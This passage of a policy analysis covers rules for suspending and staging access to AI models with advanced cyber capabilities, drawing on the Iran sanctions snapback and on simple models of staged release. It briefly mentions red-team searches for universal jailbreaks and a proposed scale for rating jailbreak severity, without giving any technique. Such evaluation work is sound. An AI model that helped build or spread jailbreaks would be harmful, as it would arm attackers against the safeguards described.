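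| Automatic return | An event or a formal notice, unless somebody acts to stop it | The event and the date | A false alarm is hard to stop |

Anthropic and its partners have begun drafting a scale that could be used to state what triggers a suspension. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first measure. A company should not set the standard for its own suspension, but a regulator could adopt such a scale and choose the score that requires suspension.

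The vetted-access rule could use the test that justified the release as its trigger for suspending access. If the laboratory confirms a technique that lets ordinary users break into more than 2 of the 50 sampled programs, the regulator would suspend access within 24 hours and publish its finding within a week. The regulator could also suspend access because of an unforeseen danger, but only for 14 days unless an independent reviewer agrees to a longer suspension. Users might still face short interruptions, but long, unexplained ones would be much less likely.

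### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained the best-known design for reimposing restrictions automatically. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in January 2016 the UN Security Council's earlier sanctions ended. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it considered a serious breach. The sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Russia and China, which could have vetoed new sanctions, therefore could not veto the return of the old ones.

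To protect investors, the drafters agreed that if the sanctions returned, they would not apply to contracts already signed, as long as the work complied with the deal. This protection did not cover national sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The French oil company Total then abandoned a large gas project in Iran.

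Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback, but most Council members held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave formal notice to trigger it on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only 4 of the 9 votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time. Iran, Russia and China refused to accept them as valid.

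The clause worked as its drafters intended, since two permanent members opposed the sanctions and could not block them. But only the last step was automatic. Iran exceeded the limits for six years before the Europeans gave notice, shortly before their right to do so was due to expire on 18 October 2025. An expiry date on a power to reimpose restrictions can push its holders to use it before it lapses.

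Letting any one party trigger the return of restrictions makes obstruction difficult but false alarms more likely. If six parties each have a 5 percent chance a year of giving notice without good reason, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will do so within two years. Suppliers who needed those two years to earn their 5 units would not pay for repairs. A drafter could require two parties to give notice together. The 30 days would need to be much shorter for a model that helps attackers, because they could do most of the harm in the first week.

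### Planned stages

A company can avoid some sudden reversals by opening access gradually. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026, but neither published a test for moving to the next stage.

| Model | First stage | Wider access | Condition stated beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Vetted defenders, from April | A public version with safeguards, in June | Safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs |
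| Claude Mythos 5, then 5.1 and 5.2 | Vetted partners, from June | More organisations, through verification programmes | Expansion "in consultation with the US government" |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Government-approved customers, from June | Due after a temporary period | None in the announcement as AP reported it |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber capabilities | A group of testers, from September | Wider access for defenders | OpenAI's confidence that the model has the right calibration |

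In April, Anthropic had at least named an intermediate step. Willison quotes its plan to launch the new safeguards with a less dangerous Claude Opus model first and refine them there. This was sensible because use by vetted defenders reveals little about how the public would try to misuse a model, while a public release exposes the safeguards to people who want to get round them.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* gives some of the evidence behind the June release. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. If Anthropic had announced in April what test results it required for release, outsiders could have judged whether the institute's finding should have delayed it.

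Anthropic said that by late November security teams and life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2, whereas most of the first partners had needed an invitation. The company still had not said under what conditions it would end the vetting.

When OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, Altman wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". AP reported that OpenAI called the limit temporary. From that description, a customer outside the approved group could not tell how long the limit would last or what might end it sooner.

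### How fast to move between stages

A first stage is worth having if it reveals danger before much harm is done. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that defences are inadequate, and that benefits and harm are both proportional to the number of users. The regulator opens access to a few users and watches for attacks. If defences are inadequate, there is a 90 percent chance that it sees a warning and stops. If it sees no warning, it opens access to everyone.

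| Share of users in the first stage | Average result for society |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 3.9 |
| 10 percent | 0.8 |
| Everyone at once, with no power to reimpose | −30 |

The smaller stage does better here only because it is assumed to be as informative as the larger one. If a stage with 1 percent of users revealed the danger only half the time, the result would be about −11, and the regulator should leave the rule in place. A short stage can also miss the danger, because attackers may wait for full access before using what they have learned.

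In a 2026 paper, the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo studied how to regulate a technology when nobody knows how evidence of its dangers will arrive. Gan reports that they show that an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the pace of development that changes as the regulator learns, gives the best worst-case guarantee. Other rules may do better if the evidence arrives in a convenient way, but none guarantees as good a result in the worst case.

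Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), helps explain why. A developer that learns about the risks in private may become slightly more optimistic each month and continue for far too long. A tax on development may not stop the developer, but a hard limit does. If the regulator also learns about the risks, it should move the limit.

For the vetted-access rule, this suggests a monthly cap on new users. The regulator would raise the cap after good test results and lower it after a warning. If it published the formula in advance, suppliers could estimate how much their repairs would speed up the release. A rule chosen for the worst case can be slower than necessary in other cases, so a regulator with reliable evidence about how soon attacks would become visible might get a better average result from a schedule based on that evidence.
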